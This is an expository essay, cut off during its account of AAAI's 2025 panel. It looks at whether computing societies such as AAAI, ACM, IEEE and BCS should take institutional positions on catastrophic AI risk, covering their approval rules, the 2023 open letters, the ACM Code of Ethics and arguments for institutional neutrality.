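# Should professional societies like AAAI, ACM and IEEE take public positions on AI risk?

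## Who can speak for a computing society

Professional societies are membership bodies for a scholarly or technical field. They run conferences and journals, and some also set ethical codes or technical standards. Computing has several, including the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and Britain's BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT. People inside and outside these bodies disagree about whether they should take public positions on catastrophic AI risk, which is the possibility that AI causes harm to a whole society or all of humanity, including human extinction or lasting loss of human control.

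Members disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is, about regulation, and about a pause, meaning a deliberate halt or delay in training or releasing more powerful AI systems. Some argue that a body of experts owes the public a warning when it sees a serious danger. Others favor institutional neutrality, the principle that a scholarly body should host debate among its members without taking sides.

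Outsiders cannot always tell when a society has taken an institutional position, because a panel, a committee or a group of former presidents may publish something under the society's logo without committing the society to it. An institutional position is a statement that the society issues in its own name through its authorised procedure.

### The four societies

AAAI, founded in 1979, is the only one of the four devoted to AI alone. It is a nonprofit scientific society, incorporated in California as a public benefit corporation with scientific and educational purposes. Its listed activities include conferences, a magazine and "governmental outreach". Its current mission is to "advance and integrate safe and responsible AI to benefit society". Members who want a warning about catastrophic risk can point to the word "safe" in that mission, while their opponents can reply that a society for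 research and education makes AI safer by doing research and education.

ACM covers the whole of computing. It is a not-for-profit membership corporation that began in 1947 and had about 110,000 members in 2022, according to Wikipedia's *Association for Computing Machinery*. ACM's constitution commits it to "fostering the open interchange of information" and to promoting high professional and ethical standards, two aims that can conflict when members argue over a public statement.

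IEEE is a not-for-profit corporation under New York law and describes itself as the world's largest technical professional organisation. It has ten geographic regions, a national arm called IEEE-USA, and many subject societies, such as the IEEE Computer Society. Many of these units can issue their own statements.

BCS says it has over 70,000 members from universities, industry and government. Its Royal Charter dates from 1984. The Charity Commission's *Governing document: The British Computer Society* records its charitable purpose, which is to promote the study and practice of computing and advance knowledge of it for the public's benefit.

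### From a conference to an institutional position

A society commits itself least when it holds a conference. Reviewers accept papers for their quality, and readers don't take an accepted paper for the society's opinion. The society acts as a convenor, bringing people together to discuss a question and reporting what they said without endorsing an answer. A panel report commits the society more, because it chooses the panellists and publishes their findings. AAAI presidents have appointed several such panels.

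Leaders can also write a letter as individuals. Their office gives the letter prestige, but the society's governing body does not vote on it. A committee statement has more formal standing because the society has set up the committee, given it a remit and approved the text. ACM's US committee issues policy statements of this kind.

Codes and standards differ from public statements because they are meant first for the people who build systems. The Code of Ethics in ACM's *Bylaws of the Association for Computing Machinery* applies to every member, calls for thorough evaluation of computer systems "including analysis of possible risks", and treats violations as inconsistent with membership. IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* makes recommendations to designers of autonomous systems but does not bind members. A code can therefore bind members more tightly than any public statement without taking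 a position on, say, whether governments should halt the training of large models.

Approval rules matter most for institutional positions, because these commit the society itself on a public question. The four societies have quite different rules.

### Who must approve

IEEE has the most elaborate rules. Its policy manual (IEEE, 2017) defined a position statement as the organisation's definitive stance on a public policy question and required each one to be adopted by the Board of Directors. A technology policy whitepaper, by contrast, could set out the risks and benefits of several policy options but could not recommend one, endorse a bill or argue for an outcome. Letters, speeches and testimony normally had to rest on an already approved position. Most positions lapsed at the end of the year in which their third anniversary fell, unless renewed.

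The 2017 manual also directed IEEE and its units not to take a position when members lacked broad consensus, in normal circumstances, unless the text acknowledged the contrary views of a significant minority. The manual suggested publishing a whitepaper instead. Under this rule, IEEE could take a position on extinction risk, but the text would normally have to acknowledge that many engineers disagreed.

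That system remains largely in place. Under IEEE's *Policy Positions* (2026), the Board approves IEEE-wide positions on behalf of the global membership, and units may speak within their geographic, technical or mission scope if they do not contradict IEEE's global policies. A unit's document must be approved by its own governing body and also reviewed and approved by a central body, the Global Policy Caucus. The IEEE Computer Society's *Policies & Procedures Manual and Operations Handbooks* (2024) names the Board of Governors as the society's approving body, or its Executive Committee when time is short. At IEEE-USA, a draft goes from an expert committee to a vice president and the Government Relations Council, then through a communications review, and finally to the IEEE-USA board.

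This layering makes the phrase "IEEE says" unreliable. *Effective Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is an institutional position, but of IEEE-USA, whose board adopted it that November. The 2017 manual required every unit to end such a statement with a disclaimer that it represented the judgement of a group of members with expertise in the subject and did not necessarily reflect the views of IEEE or its other units. IEEE places a similar notice above the unit positions on its *Education* page, where it also notes that it has no global position on education. The manual encouraged individual members to take part in policy work as private citizens, for example by contacting government officials. They could mention their IEEE membership if they made clear that they did not represent the organisation.

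ACM's highest authority is a 16-member Council, according to ACM's *About Governance*, but policy statements do not normally need the Council's vote. Under ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Operating Procedures* (2025), a subcommittee of volunteers drafts a text, the full committee comments on it, and the committee's five-member executive and ACM's management give final approval. ACM's president appoints the committee's chair and vice chair. The procedures prescribe no disclaimer and have no equivalent of IEEE's rule on minority views. ACM describes the committee's work as "entirely non-partisan and apolitical", which rules out party politics more clearly than contested judgements about AI.

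ACM's bylaws provide a way to consult all members on a "question of importance", which may concern the association's public position. The secretary/treasurer can write to members for their views, collect replies for 30 days and present them to the Council. If the question goes to a formal ballot, a plurality of valid votes decides it. A position on catastrophic risk adopted by such a ballot would have a much better claim to represent the membership than one approved by a committee, although a large group could still have voted against it.

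AAAI has fewer rules on public statements. Its bylaws have no article on them and prescribe no disclaimer, so the decision falls to the Executive Council, which exercises all corporate powers. The Council consists of four officers, twelve councillors elected by the members, and six non-voting committee chairs. A simple majority of the councillors present at a meeting with a quorum can act for the society. In principle, a small group could commit AAAI to a view on extinction risk without asking the members. The members have some recourse, since five percent of them can call a special meeting for any lawful purpose. The president runs the society day to day, but the bylaws give the president no separate power to announce positions.

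BCS works through its Trustee Board, which delegates authority to boards, committees and specialist groups under the rules on officers' responsibilities (BCS, 2015). A separate Council represents the members, elects the president and advises the trustees, according to BCS's *Members' Regulations*. The chair of a member group must get clearance from the staff Policy and PR Team before the group contacts any politician or civil servant, and individual members must seek the team's advice if they intend to mention BCS. On technical standards, BCS's *External Representation Policy* (2023) requires members without authorisation to make clear that their views are their own. Even with these controls, BCS sent evidence in its own name in April 2026 to parliamentary inquiries on AI in medicine and on AI and the workforce.

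### What the law allows

All four bodies have charitable status, which does not forbid them from taking positions on public issues in either country. AAAI and ACM fall under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which exempts charitable, scientific and educational organisations from income tax, and IEEE is also a US public charity. AAAI's bylaws set out the main limits. "No substantial part" of its activities may consist of attempts to influence legislation, and it may not intervene in a campaign on behalf of any candidate for public office.

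Whether the lobbying limit applies to a statement depends on what the society asks for. A society would not be lobbying if it declared that extinction from AI is a serious possibility, or if it urged companies to pause training voluntarily. Calling on Congress to enact a moratorium would count as lobbying, but it would still be lawful as long as lobbying remained a small part of the society's work.

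In England and Wales, a charity may campaign for a change in law or policy if doing so advances its charitable purposes. It may not support a political party or make political activity its reason for existing. BCS could easily tie a statement on AI regulation to its purpose of advancing computing for the public's benefit. The Charity Commission's *Governance: The British Computer Society* lists a policy on campaigns and political activity among the institute's policies. Whether to speak or stay neutral is therefore mostly for the societies to decide.

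### The AAAI leaders' letter of 2023

The difference between a society and its leaders mattered in practice in the spring of 2023, during intense public argument about AI risk. Nineteen people signed *Working Together on Our Future with AI*, a letter that AAAI carries on its website. They were AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi of IBM; its president-elect, Stephen Smith of Carnegie Mellon University; and seventeen former presidents, the earliest of whom, Ed Feigenbaum, took office in 1980.

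The signatories wrote as "researchers who have served in leadership positions" and offered what they called a balanced perspective. They began with benefits, from screening for cancer to predicting protein structures. The risks they named were errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy, new tools for bad actors, and effects on jobs. They mentioned neither extinction nor a pause. They referred to long-run effects only when mentioning conferences and workshops that study "both the short-term and longer-term effects of AI".

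They asked governments to fund research on large-scale models and on AI's wider social influence, encourage good practice in risk assessment, "insightfully regulate applications" and stop criminal uses. They wrote that companies should find ways to give university researchers access to their models, resources and expertise, and should share information about their work on safety, reliability and fairness. They encouraged AAAI and its members to expand their efforts on safety and ethics, reward strong work on both subjects and include them in the flagship conferences.

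Those last requests show the letter's status better than its list of names does, because the signatories addressed AAAI as one of the parties that ought to do more, which would be odd for AAAI to do in its own voice. According to the closing line, the views are those "of the signatories and do not necessarily reflect those of their institutions". The letter is therefore not an institutional position, even though nearly every living person whose authority a reader might associate with AAAI seems to support it. A casual reader who found it on the society's website could easily miss the distinction.

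Two other letters from the same months went much further. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* proposed no measures, but said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

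The AAAI leaders and the pause campaigners differed most over what to control. The AAAI leaders wanted governments to regulate how people use AI, while the campaigners wanted limits on training itself, with regulators tracking the most capable systems and large concentrations of computing power. A person could still hold both views, because the pause would have covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4 and its supporters also wanted public money for safety research.

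Bart Selman of Cornell University, AAAI's president from 2020 to 2022, signed both the pause letter and the AAAI leaders' letter. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, president from 2007 to 2009, signed the leaders' letter and the extinction statement. At least two of the nineteen people who signed the leaders' letter were therefore willing to go further elsewhere. A joint letter contains what its signatories can agree on, so what this one left out is weak evidence of their individual views.

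The other two documents identify the men differently. Horvitz appears on the extinction statement as Microsoft's chief scientific officer, with no mention of AAAI. Selman appears on the pause letter as a Cornell professor and "past president of AAAI". That description was accurate, and AAAI's bylaws have no equivalent of the IEEE rule that members who cite their affiliation must make clear that they speak for themselves. But the description put AAAI's name beside a demand for a pause that came from individuals.

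## The case for taking public positions

People who want the societies to speak argue that computing professionals owe the public their judgement of any serious danger they see in their own work. Members of the profession ask the public to trust their work and promise in return to put the public good first. They also know more than outsiders do about how computer systems fail.

On this view, individuals cannot fulfil that duty alone. Outsiders cannot tell whether a worried engineer speaks for most of the field or only a few people in it, and engineers whose employers build the system may lose their jobs for speaking out. A society has a recognised name and many members, and it does not depend on a single employer.

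### The 2018 ACM Code

The ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct offers the best textual support for this argument. ACM's Council adopted the current version in June 2018, replacing one from 1992. The task force that revised it explained its reasons in *Making a Positive Impact*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*. In 1992, computers printed bills and controlled a few well-defined processes, but a quarter of a century later they helped decide who got a heart transplant. By then, many of the questions reaching ACM's ethics committee concerned AI, machine learning and robotics.

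The task force's first draft added two clauses. One required proper care for systems that become part of society's infrastructure. The other was a paramountcy clause, which establishes which obligation professionals should put first when principles conflict. It made the public good "a central concern" in all professional computing work. The adopted text (ACM, 2018) strengthened this wording, calling the public good "the central concern" and "the paramount consideration".

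Several other principles are relevant to public warnings. Principle 1.1 obliges computing professionals, "both individually and collectively", to use their skills for society's benefit. Principle 1.2 requires them to report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm". The first draft limited this duty to the work environment and to serious harm, but the final text has neither limit.

Principle 2.5 gives professionals a special responsibility to provide "objective, credible evaluations and testimony" to the public as well as to employers and clients. They should take "extraordinary care" to identify and mitigate risks in machine learning systems. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess it frequently as it evolves in use, or not deploy it. Principle 2.7 adds a duty to help the public understand computing and to correct misleading information about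 it.

These duties all fall on computing professionals, and none requires ACM to issue statements. Principle 3.2 comes closest, noting that technical organisations affect the wider society and that their leaders should accept the resulting responsibilities. Cherri Pancake, then ACM's president, wrote in a foreword to the booklet that ACM should help steer the effects of computing for the better.

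The Code also forbids members to speak for an organisation without authority. Supporters of public positions can therefore argue that if the duty is partly collective and members may not speak for ACM on their own, ACM's authorised bodies have to do it. This reading is reasonable, though members can also act collectively outside ACM, as the signatories of the 2023 open letters did.

### Vardi's columns

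Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University who edited *Communications of the ACM* from 2008 to 2017, has urged ACM for years to accept this responsibility. In *How To Be An Ethical Technologist*, he recalls Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which formed in the early 1980s in response to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the proposed American shield against nuclear missiles. The group, which dissolved in 2013, argued that nobody had the technology to write software reliable enough for the shield.

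Many organisations now work on the responsible use of technology, but Vardi thinks that the people who create it still "lack a coherent voice". ACM has policy committees, an ethics code and outside partnerships, but he finds them dispersed and uncoordinated. He wants a central effort within ACM to make the society a leading voice on social responsibility.

The missile-defence group is a good precedent for technical experts speaking on questions of war and peace, because its central claim was about software. It is a weaker precedent for ACM, because people joined the group because they shared its concerns, whereas people join ACM for many reasons and may disagree with its statements.

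Vardi's March 2022 column, *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior*, describes what can happen to employees who write about risks. In 2020, Google managers asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, to withdraw an unpublished paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru left the company amid the dispute, and Google later fired Margaret Mitchell, another leading researcher on the team. In response, ACM's Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) suspended Google's sponsorship.

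Vardi had seen almost no other serious discussion within ACM of its relations with such companies. He mainly criticised surveillance capitalism, the collection of personal data for profit, which he considers legal but unethical. He pointed out that Google supports the $1 million prize that comes with the Turing Award, ACM's highest honour. Gebru's case strengthens the argument that employees need an outside body to speak for them, but Google's support for the prize gives some reason to doubt that ACM is independent enough to do this.

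A year later, soon after the release of ChatGPT, Vardi returned to the subject in *Who Is Responsible Around Here?* (2023), which discusses an ACM policy statement and the White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights. According to the summary in Communications of the ACM, he wanted people to stop talking about "Responsible AI" and wanted computing professionals to accept responsibility themselves, "starting with ACM!"

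Vardi came closer to discussing catastrophic risk in *Considering the Impact of Technology on Society*, an interview in Communications of the ACM. He applied the AI researcher Stuart Russell's question, "What if we succeed?", to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. He found it amazing how few people had asked that question.

He also suggested why the profession avoids such questions. After he gave a talk on automation and jobs, a listener told him not to give talks like that because they would be bad for funding. Many academics get money from technology companies, many of their students go to work there, and he said ACM "is embedded with these companies". But he thought that a 2006 ACM study he had co-sponsored, on how offshoring affected the computing profession, had "made quite an impact". With that study, ACM had already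 investigated a contested question in which its members had a direct stake.

### ACM's statements on AI

ACM has taken public positions on some AI risks, although not on extinction. Its Technology Policy Council oversees ACM's policy work and issues statements with the US and Europe committees. In October 2022, the two committees jointly published nine principles for algorithmic systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or parole.

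The *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022) asks designers to have expertise in the field where a system will operate and a scientific basis for its use. It opposes deploying systems without such a basis, such as those that infer personality from a photograph of a face. Other principles cover harm, security and privacy, transparency, explanation, maintenance, auditing, accountability and environmental impact. The statement also says that organisations should be responsible for decisions made with algorithms even when they cannot explain in detail how the algorithms reached them.

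Most of this is guidance for builders and operators, but some of it is advocacy. The authors wrote that policymakers "should mandate that audit trails be used" and that systems with a critical impact on life should undergo independent verification. They argued that market forces are unlikely to make companies weigh risks to society properly when their own interests differ. ACM (2022) presented the principles more gently, as a way to prompt discussion and research, and warned against a single approach for every system. The authors had mainly discrimination and error in mind, and did not discuss human extinction or loss of control over AI.

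The council's statement on generative AI, dated 27 June 2023, has a much more alarmed introduction. *GenAI*, a post by ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI), reproduces it. The council wrote that generative systems could cause "significant or even catastrophic harm" and that existing ways of avoiding such harm probably would not suffice. This came close to an institutional warning about catastrophe, but the specific concerns the introduction lists include accuracy, disinformation, security and jobs. It does not define "catastrophic", so readers worried about extinction and readers worried about mass fraud could both agree with it.

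The council set out thirteen principles and kept five of them unchanged from the 2022 list. Four are new and concern limits on use, ownership, control over personal data, and the ability to correct errors. The other four are adapted from the 2022 list and cover transparency, auditing, environmental impact, and security and privacy.

The ACM authors also thought that the spread of generative AI had made it necessary to regulate certain high-risk uses in the United States, according to BigDATAwire's *Regs Needed for High-Risk AI, ACM Says* (2023). Jeanna Matthews, one of the authors, contrasted these with harmless uses such as writing a poem, or polishing prose on a subject the user knows well enough to check. Like the AAAI leaders that spring, the ACM authors focused on how people use AI. They did not call for a pause in training.

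That summer, ACM also published a TechBrief on generative AI. TechBriefs are short bulletins meant to inform policymakers without advocating a particular policy. This one warned of large-scale risks to "individuals, society, and the planet" from rapid commercialisation. It concluded that reducing these risks would require a rapid, internationally coordinated response, that rules should cover every stage from design to deployment, and that controls should be proportionate to each product's risks. It endorsed no bill, but a policymaker who accepted its conclusions would have to reject light regulation, so information for policymakers can come quite close to advocacy.

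In 2023, the executive committee of ACM's FAccT conference and more than 250 members of its community signed a call for policy based on existing research into the harms of AI. They wrote that tools for building a safer technological future already existed and asked policymakers to "fully deploy them". They signed as a committee and as individuals, so the call did not commit the rest of ACM.

### IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design

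IEEE instead tried to turn ethical concerns into engineering practice. Its standards association, the body behind the Wi-Fi standard, launched a Global Initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems in early 2016. One committee co-chair, writing in Robohub's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), was delighted because IEEE had an international reach that most earlier ethics projects lacked.

Several hundred people from six continents joined the initiative. They worked in committees on subjects such as law, personal data and weapons. In December 2016 they published a first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* for comment and received over two hundred pages of feedback. The second version added five sections to the original eight and again invited comments. According to IEEE's *Executive Summary* of that version, its recommendations were candidates that the committees would vote on before the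 final edition, planned for 2019.

That edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* set out eight general principles, including human rights, transparency, accountability and awareness of misuse, and offered guidance for standards, certification and legislation. Francesca Rossi, who later signed the 2023 leaders' letter as AAAI's president, sat on the initiative's executive committee and co-chaired its committee on building values into autonomous systems.

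*Ethically Aligned Design* is not an official IEEE position. According to a notice in the final edition, its views are those of the authors and do not necessarily reflect IEEE's policy. IEEE attached a similar disclaimer to the second version.

The work inspired a series of IEEE standards projects, numbered P7000 to P7010. The first was a process for dealing with ethical concerns during system design. Others covered the transparency of autonomous systems, data privacy, algorithmic bias, and measures of human wellbeing. None of the eleven titles mentions AGI or catastrophic risk, though P7009, on the fail-safe design of autonomous systems, concerns a related engineering problem. A standard can change what companies build even when people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, because an engineer who doubts AI could ever cause one may still want a machine that fails safely.

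The initiative did address more extreme dangers in its drafts. IEEE's first version had a seven-page chapter on the safety of AGI and artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The heading in the second version's summary referred to "alleged" AGI. The drafters cited some theories that unintended behaviour would become "increasingly dangerous and difficult to correct" as systems approached and passed human level. They thought some designs for such systems would probably be impossible to align with human interests, and advised developers to study how different designs behave as they become more capable.

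That chapter did not appear in the final edition. IEEE cited "timing reasons" and said the chapter could appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or another IEEE publication once it had passed review and IEEE had accepted it. IEEE therefore published its main work on AI ethics without the chapter closest to catastrophic risk. But the omission is weak evidence that IEEE wanted to avoid the subject, because chapters on autonomous weapons and extended reality missed the edition for the same stated reason, and extended reality is less controversial.

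### The BCS letter of July 2023

BCS addressed existential risk more directly than ACM or IEEE, and it argued against alarm. It wrote and circulated an open letter to "counter 'A.I. doom'", which it published on 18 July 2023. More than 1,370 people signed, most of them in the UK, including company founders, chief executives and academics. Taylor (2023) reported the letter for Fortune in *A.I. experts downplay 'nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords'*. The signatories agreed that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity" and would be a transformative force for good if people made the right decisions about its development and use.

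They wanted strong rules, a robust code of conduct and international collaboration, and thought Britain could lead by setting professional and technical standards for jobs in AI. BCS's chief executive, Rashik Parmar, said "licensed and ethical professionals" should create and manage AI under standards recognised across borders. BCS rejected the proposed six-month pause as unrealistic and helpful to bad actors. It seems to have worried that careful developers would stop while careless or hostile ones carried on.

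The letter was formally a statement by its signatories, but BCS played a much larger part in it than AAAI did in its leaders' letter. BCS wrote the text, gathered the names and issued its own statement alongside. Parmar said the letter showed that "the tech community doesn't believe" in a nightmare ending. The signatures cannot establish that, because people who sign open letters are not a representative sample. Even if all the signatories belonged to BCS, they would make up only about 2% of its membership. The pause letter had around twenty times as many names by May, and it didn't show what the tech community believed either.

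Flatly denying that AI poses an existential threat is also hard to defend, because it requires confidence that the risk is close to zero. Someone could agree with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction while thinking the risk quite small. Professional standards may well reduce the danger, but the need for good decisions is a reason to think that bad ones could do serious damage.

BCS also had an interest in its proposed remedy, because it awards chartered status to IT professionals and would probably gain from licensing. Licensing may still be a good idea, but a society's public position can reflect the society's own interests, as a company's can.

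### From a public duty to a disputed forecast

The BCS letter appeared three weeks after ACM's council had warned of "even catastrophic harm". They do not strictly contradict each other, because a catastrophe need not threaten humanity's existence. But a government official who read both would have received quite different advice from two bodies that claim to serve the public good. A duty to speak does not determine what a society should say, since members who fear AI can cite the ACM Code's duty to report risks, while members who think the fear is exaggerated can cite its duty to correct misleading information.

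The ACM Code of Ethics warns that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful" and tells professionals to assess a situation carefully before raising an alarm. The task force that drafted it also wanted the Code to express "the consensus of the computing profession" on ethical issues, and the profession has no consensus on the risk of extinction from AI. A forecast of extinction also depends on how governments, armies and companies will behave, and on systems that nobody has built yet. Computing researchers have special knowledge of only some of this.

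In *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, published in late 2024, Vardi applied the Code's test of the public good to the question of whether it is ethical to work for a large technology company. His answer was "It depends." If the test does not give a firm answer about how existing companies behave now, it is unlikely to give one about the long-run effects of future AI. That year he also called for a professional society to act as "convenor and moderator" of a conversation about AI's future, according to *Is Computing a Discipline in Crisis?* in Communications of the ACM.

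Professional societies still have some duty to inform the public when experts disagree. If many researchers think their own field could cause a catastrophe, the public has a strong interest in knowing that, and a society that hid the disagreement would fail in this duty. But it can report the disagreement without endorsing either side's forecast.

Supporters of public positions can also argue that principle 2.5 requires more than a report. It applies to systems whose future risks nobody can reliably predict, and deep disagreement among experts is some evidence that AI systems are among them. A society could therefore call for frequent testing, independent audits and the reporting of serious failures even if its members disagree about the probability of extinction. ACM took a similar approach in 2022 when it asked policymakers to mandate audit trails.

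This reasoning gives less support to a pause. The principle is about deploying a particular system, not training all systems above a certain level, and it allows developers to deploy an unpredictable system if they keep reassessing it. A society endorsing a pause would need further evidence that reassessment comes too late, for instance because a system could do irreversible damage before anyone noticed a fault.

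The campaign over missile defence suggests another kind of statement a computing society could make. Critics of the shield in the 1980s said that nobody could write reliable enough software for it, and they did not have to estimate the chance of nuclear war to say so. A computing society could similarly say whether developers can now verify that a highly capable AI system will stay under human control. Its members would still argue about the answer, but they are much better placed to judge that than to estimate the probability of human extinction.

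## The case for hosting the debate without taking sides

The best-known argument for institutional neutrality is about universities. During the protests over the Vietnam War, the president of the University of Chicago asked a faculty committee chaired by the law professor Harry Kalven to set out the university's role in politics. According to the Kalven Committee's *Report on the University's Role in Political and Social Action* (1967), a university is "the home and sponsor of critics" and "is not itself the critic".

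The committee reasoned that a university brings people together only for teaching and research. It cannot require them to agree about social policy, so if it adopts a collective position, it censures the minority who disagree. The committee also argued that individual professors and students should have complete freedom to campaign, and that the university owes them a forum for candid discussion.

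The committee allowed some exceptions. A university should defend itself when outsiders threaten its mission or free inquiry. It also has to act as an institution when it owns property, accepts money or awards honours. In exceptional cases, it may need to weigh those activities against important social values. George Stigler, an economist on the committee, dissented from this last point. He did not want the university to use such activities to promote any moral or political values.

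### From universities to professional societies

Professional societies differ from universities in ways that weaken this argument. The Kalven Committee wrote that a university "is not a trade association", but a professional society exists partly to represent a profession. Its members elect its leaders, and they can leave it more easily than professors can leave their jobs. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy defends neutrality for a university's leaders and departments but exempts scholars who act through voluntary associations.

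Most scholarly societies take public positions. Frederick Hess and Jay Greene examined 99 of them for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. They found that 80 had issued a statement on race, immigration, climate change, Russia's invasion of Ukraine or the Israel-Hamas war, according to Inside Higher Ed. Hess and Greene disapproved and wanted universities to stop paying for their staff to join such societies. Joy Connolly, president of the American Council of Learned Societies, replied that societies have a responsibility to address concerns their members raise.

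Neutrality is easier to defend on questions that researchers are still investigating. Whittington, in *The Value of Institutional Neutrality for Free Inquiry*, gives the example of rival methods for measuring gerrymandering. He argues that a political science department that formally endorsed one method would be trying to "artificially freeze the scientific process" and would discredit researchers who preferred another. AI researchers similarly disagree about catastrophic risk. If AAAI declared extinction likely or unlikely, young researchers who disagreed might worry about how its reviewers and award committees would treat them. The pressure would probably be weaker than in a university department, because AAAI does not decide who gets tenure.

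Whittington also objects that collective votes give experts and non-experts equal weight. Every ACM member presumably knows something about computing, but a database specialist may know little about controlling advanced AI. He is more comfortable with committees like the one the American Political Science Association appointed to recommend reforms to political parties, because its members and later scholars could dissent from its conclusions. AAAI's presidential panels work similarly.

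The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) takes a middle position in *On Institutional Neutrality* (2025). It rejects the Kalven Committee's claim that a university cannot take a position without inhibiting dissent, arguing that the effect depends on the subject, the wording and how well the institution protects people who disagree. It notes that the Kalven Report was itself a collective position, and that one member publicly dissented from part of it. It also warns that banning departmental statements could deprive the public of "the collective voice of experts", and suggests anonymous voting to protect dissenters. IEEE's rule on acknowledging minority views serves the same purpose, but Whittington considers published dissents inadequate because people ignore them.

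The Kalven Committee's exceptions could make a computing society's neutrality one-sided. A society could oppose a compulsory pause in AI training as a threat to free inquiry, but the general rule would stop it from supporting one. The exception might not apply to a pause that covered only the largest systems, because most academic research would be unaffected. Still, a society that wanted to be neutral about a pause would have to avoid opposing it as well as supporting it.

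### Vardi's call for a convenor

Besides urging ACM to accept responsibility, Vardi wants a professional society to host a debate. He explained why in *Is Computing a Discipline in Crisis?*, his July 2024 column in Communications of the ACM. He began with a survey of thousands of AI authors, published that January. The respondents worried about false information, manipulation of public opinion, authoritarian control and inequality, as well as extinction. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity but broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved a higher priority.

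Vardi then searched for the word "risk" in the 2024 call for papers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. He found it in a warning that papers breaking certain rules "risk being removed without consideration". He acknowledged that NeurIPS has a code of ethics and may send papers for ethical review. But he thought the field's concerns, like climate change, called for collective action and could not be dealt with by any single researcher or conference.

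The AI field is poorly organised to host this debate. ACM is the largest computing society, but the general sense is that it "lost" AI many years ago. AAAI runs its own conference, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence is independent, and attempts to bring the two together have failed. NeurIPS, which drew more than 13,000 people in 2023, has its own foundation. Vardi saw an even deeper division between academia and industry. He wrote that academics are comfortable with the ACM Code's commitment to the public good, while companies typically focus on profit and have far more data, computing power and money for research.

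Vardi wanted one of the societies to act as "convenor and moderator" of a conversation across the whole AI community. This role suits a fragmented field, because AAAI can invite a NeurIPS researcher or a company engineer to a discussion but cannot commit either of them to a position. It fits less well with his call for collective action. A moderator can help people agree, but someone then has to act on the agreement, and a society that endorses the result is no longer only moderating. A society could do both if it hosted the conversation first and was willing to take a position once its members agreed on something.

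### The panel of 2008–09

AAAI has already hosted a discussion of AI's long-term risks. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz, commissioned a panel on the subject and chaired it with Bart Selman. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng. Their task was to consider whether computers might match or surpass human intelligence, respond to fears about losing control of them, and address the "myths and potential realities" behind public anxieties.

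Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, describe the work of three subgroups. One studied the pace of progress and fears about loss of control. Another studied shorter-term challenges, including privacy, cooperation between people and machines, and the possibility that criminals or hostile governments would use AI in malware. The third discussed ethical and legal issues, such as who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake and how people might respond to machines that only appear to have feelings.

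After several months of discussion by email and phone, panellists met at Asilomar in California on 21–22 February 2009. The chairs chose Asilomar partly for its surroundings and partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Horvitz and Selman admired the biologists' sense of social responsibility and hoped to write an equally clear report. But they thought AI's situation was very different. The biologists had recently learned to modify genetic material and met during a moratorium on the research, while AI researchers said openly that they found their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

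Panellists were generally sceptical about large-scale loss of control and about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. They still wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems. Some recommended defining an intelligence explosion better, and the chairs expected technical work to clarify how likely one was. The subgroup on control suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to shorter-term problems.

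That advice took a side, because reassuring the public about catastrophic risk is as much a position as raising an alarm. A neutral host would have reported how many panellists were sceptical and what the others thought, but Horvitz and Selman give no numbers and do not present an opposing case. The advice also seems premature, because the panel saw a need for more work on how likely these outcomes were.

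Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* in a book about the singularity, a hypothetical point beyond which machine intelligence makes the human future very hard to predict. The AI researcher Itamar Arel replied that the panel's views reflected disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, which might still come fairly soon. He mentioned deep learning as one product of the brain research he found promising, and warned that dismissing such scenarios could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". The novelist Vernor Vinge, who had also written about the singularity, was less worried. He particularly agreed with the panel that better tools for collaboration are important.

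The panel seems never to have issued a final report. The chairs still described it as unissued in the 2012 reprint, and in 2026 AAAI's page on the panel links only to their interim report, slides from a 2009 briefing and a newspaper article. Horvitz continued this kind of work outside AAAI, launching the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford University in 2014. The study builds on the AAAI panel and periodically appoints new groups to assess AI's effects. Peter Stone, who had sat on the AAAI panel, chaired the first group, which reported in 2016. Repeated assessments give researchers a chance to correct earlier forecasts.

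### The panel of 2025

AAAI published a much broader study in March 2025. Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, chose 24 researchers, who worked with her from the summer of 2024 through monthly calls and a full-day meeting in January 2025. Seven people sat on both the 2008–09 and 2025 panels: Thomas Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, Eric Horvitz, Alan Mackworth, Bart Selman, Peter Stone and Milind Tambe. According to Naylor, which interviewed AAAI's executive director, the panel was meant to promote responsible AI research and public understanding.

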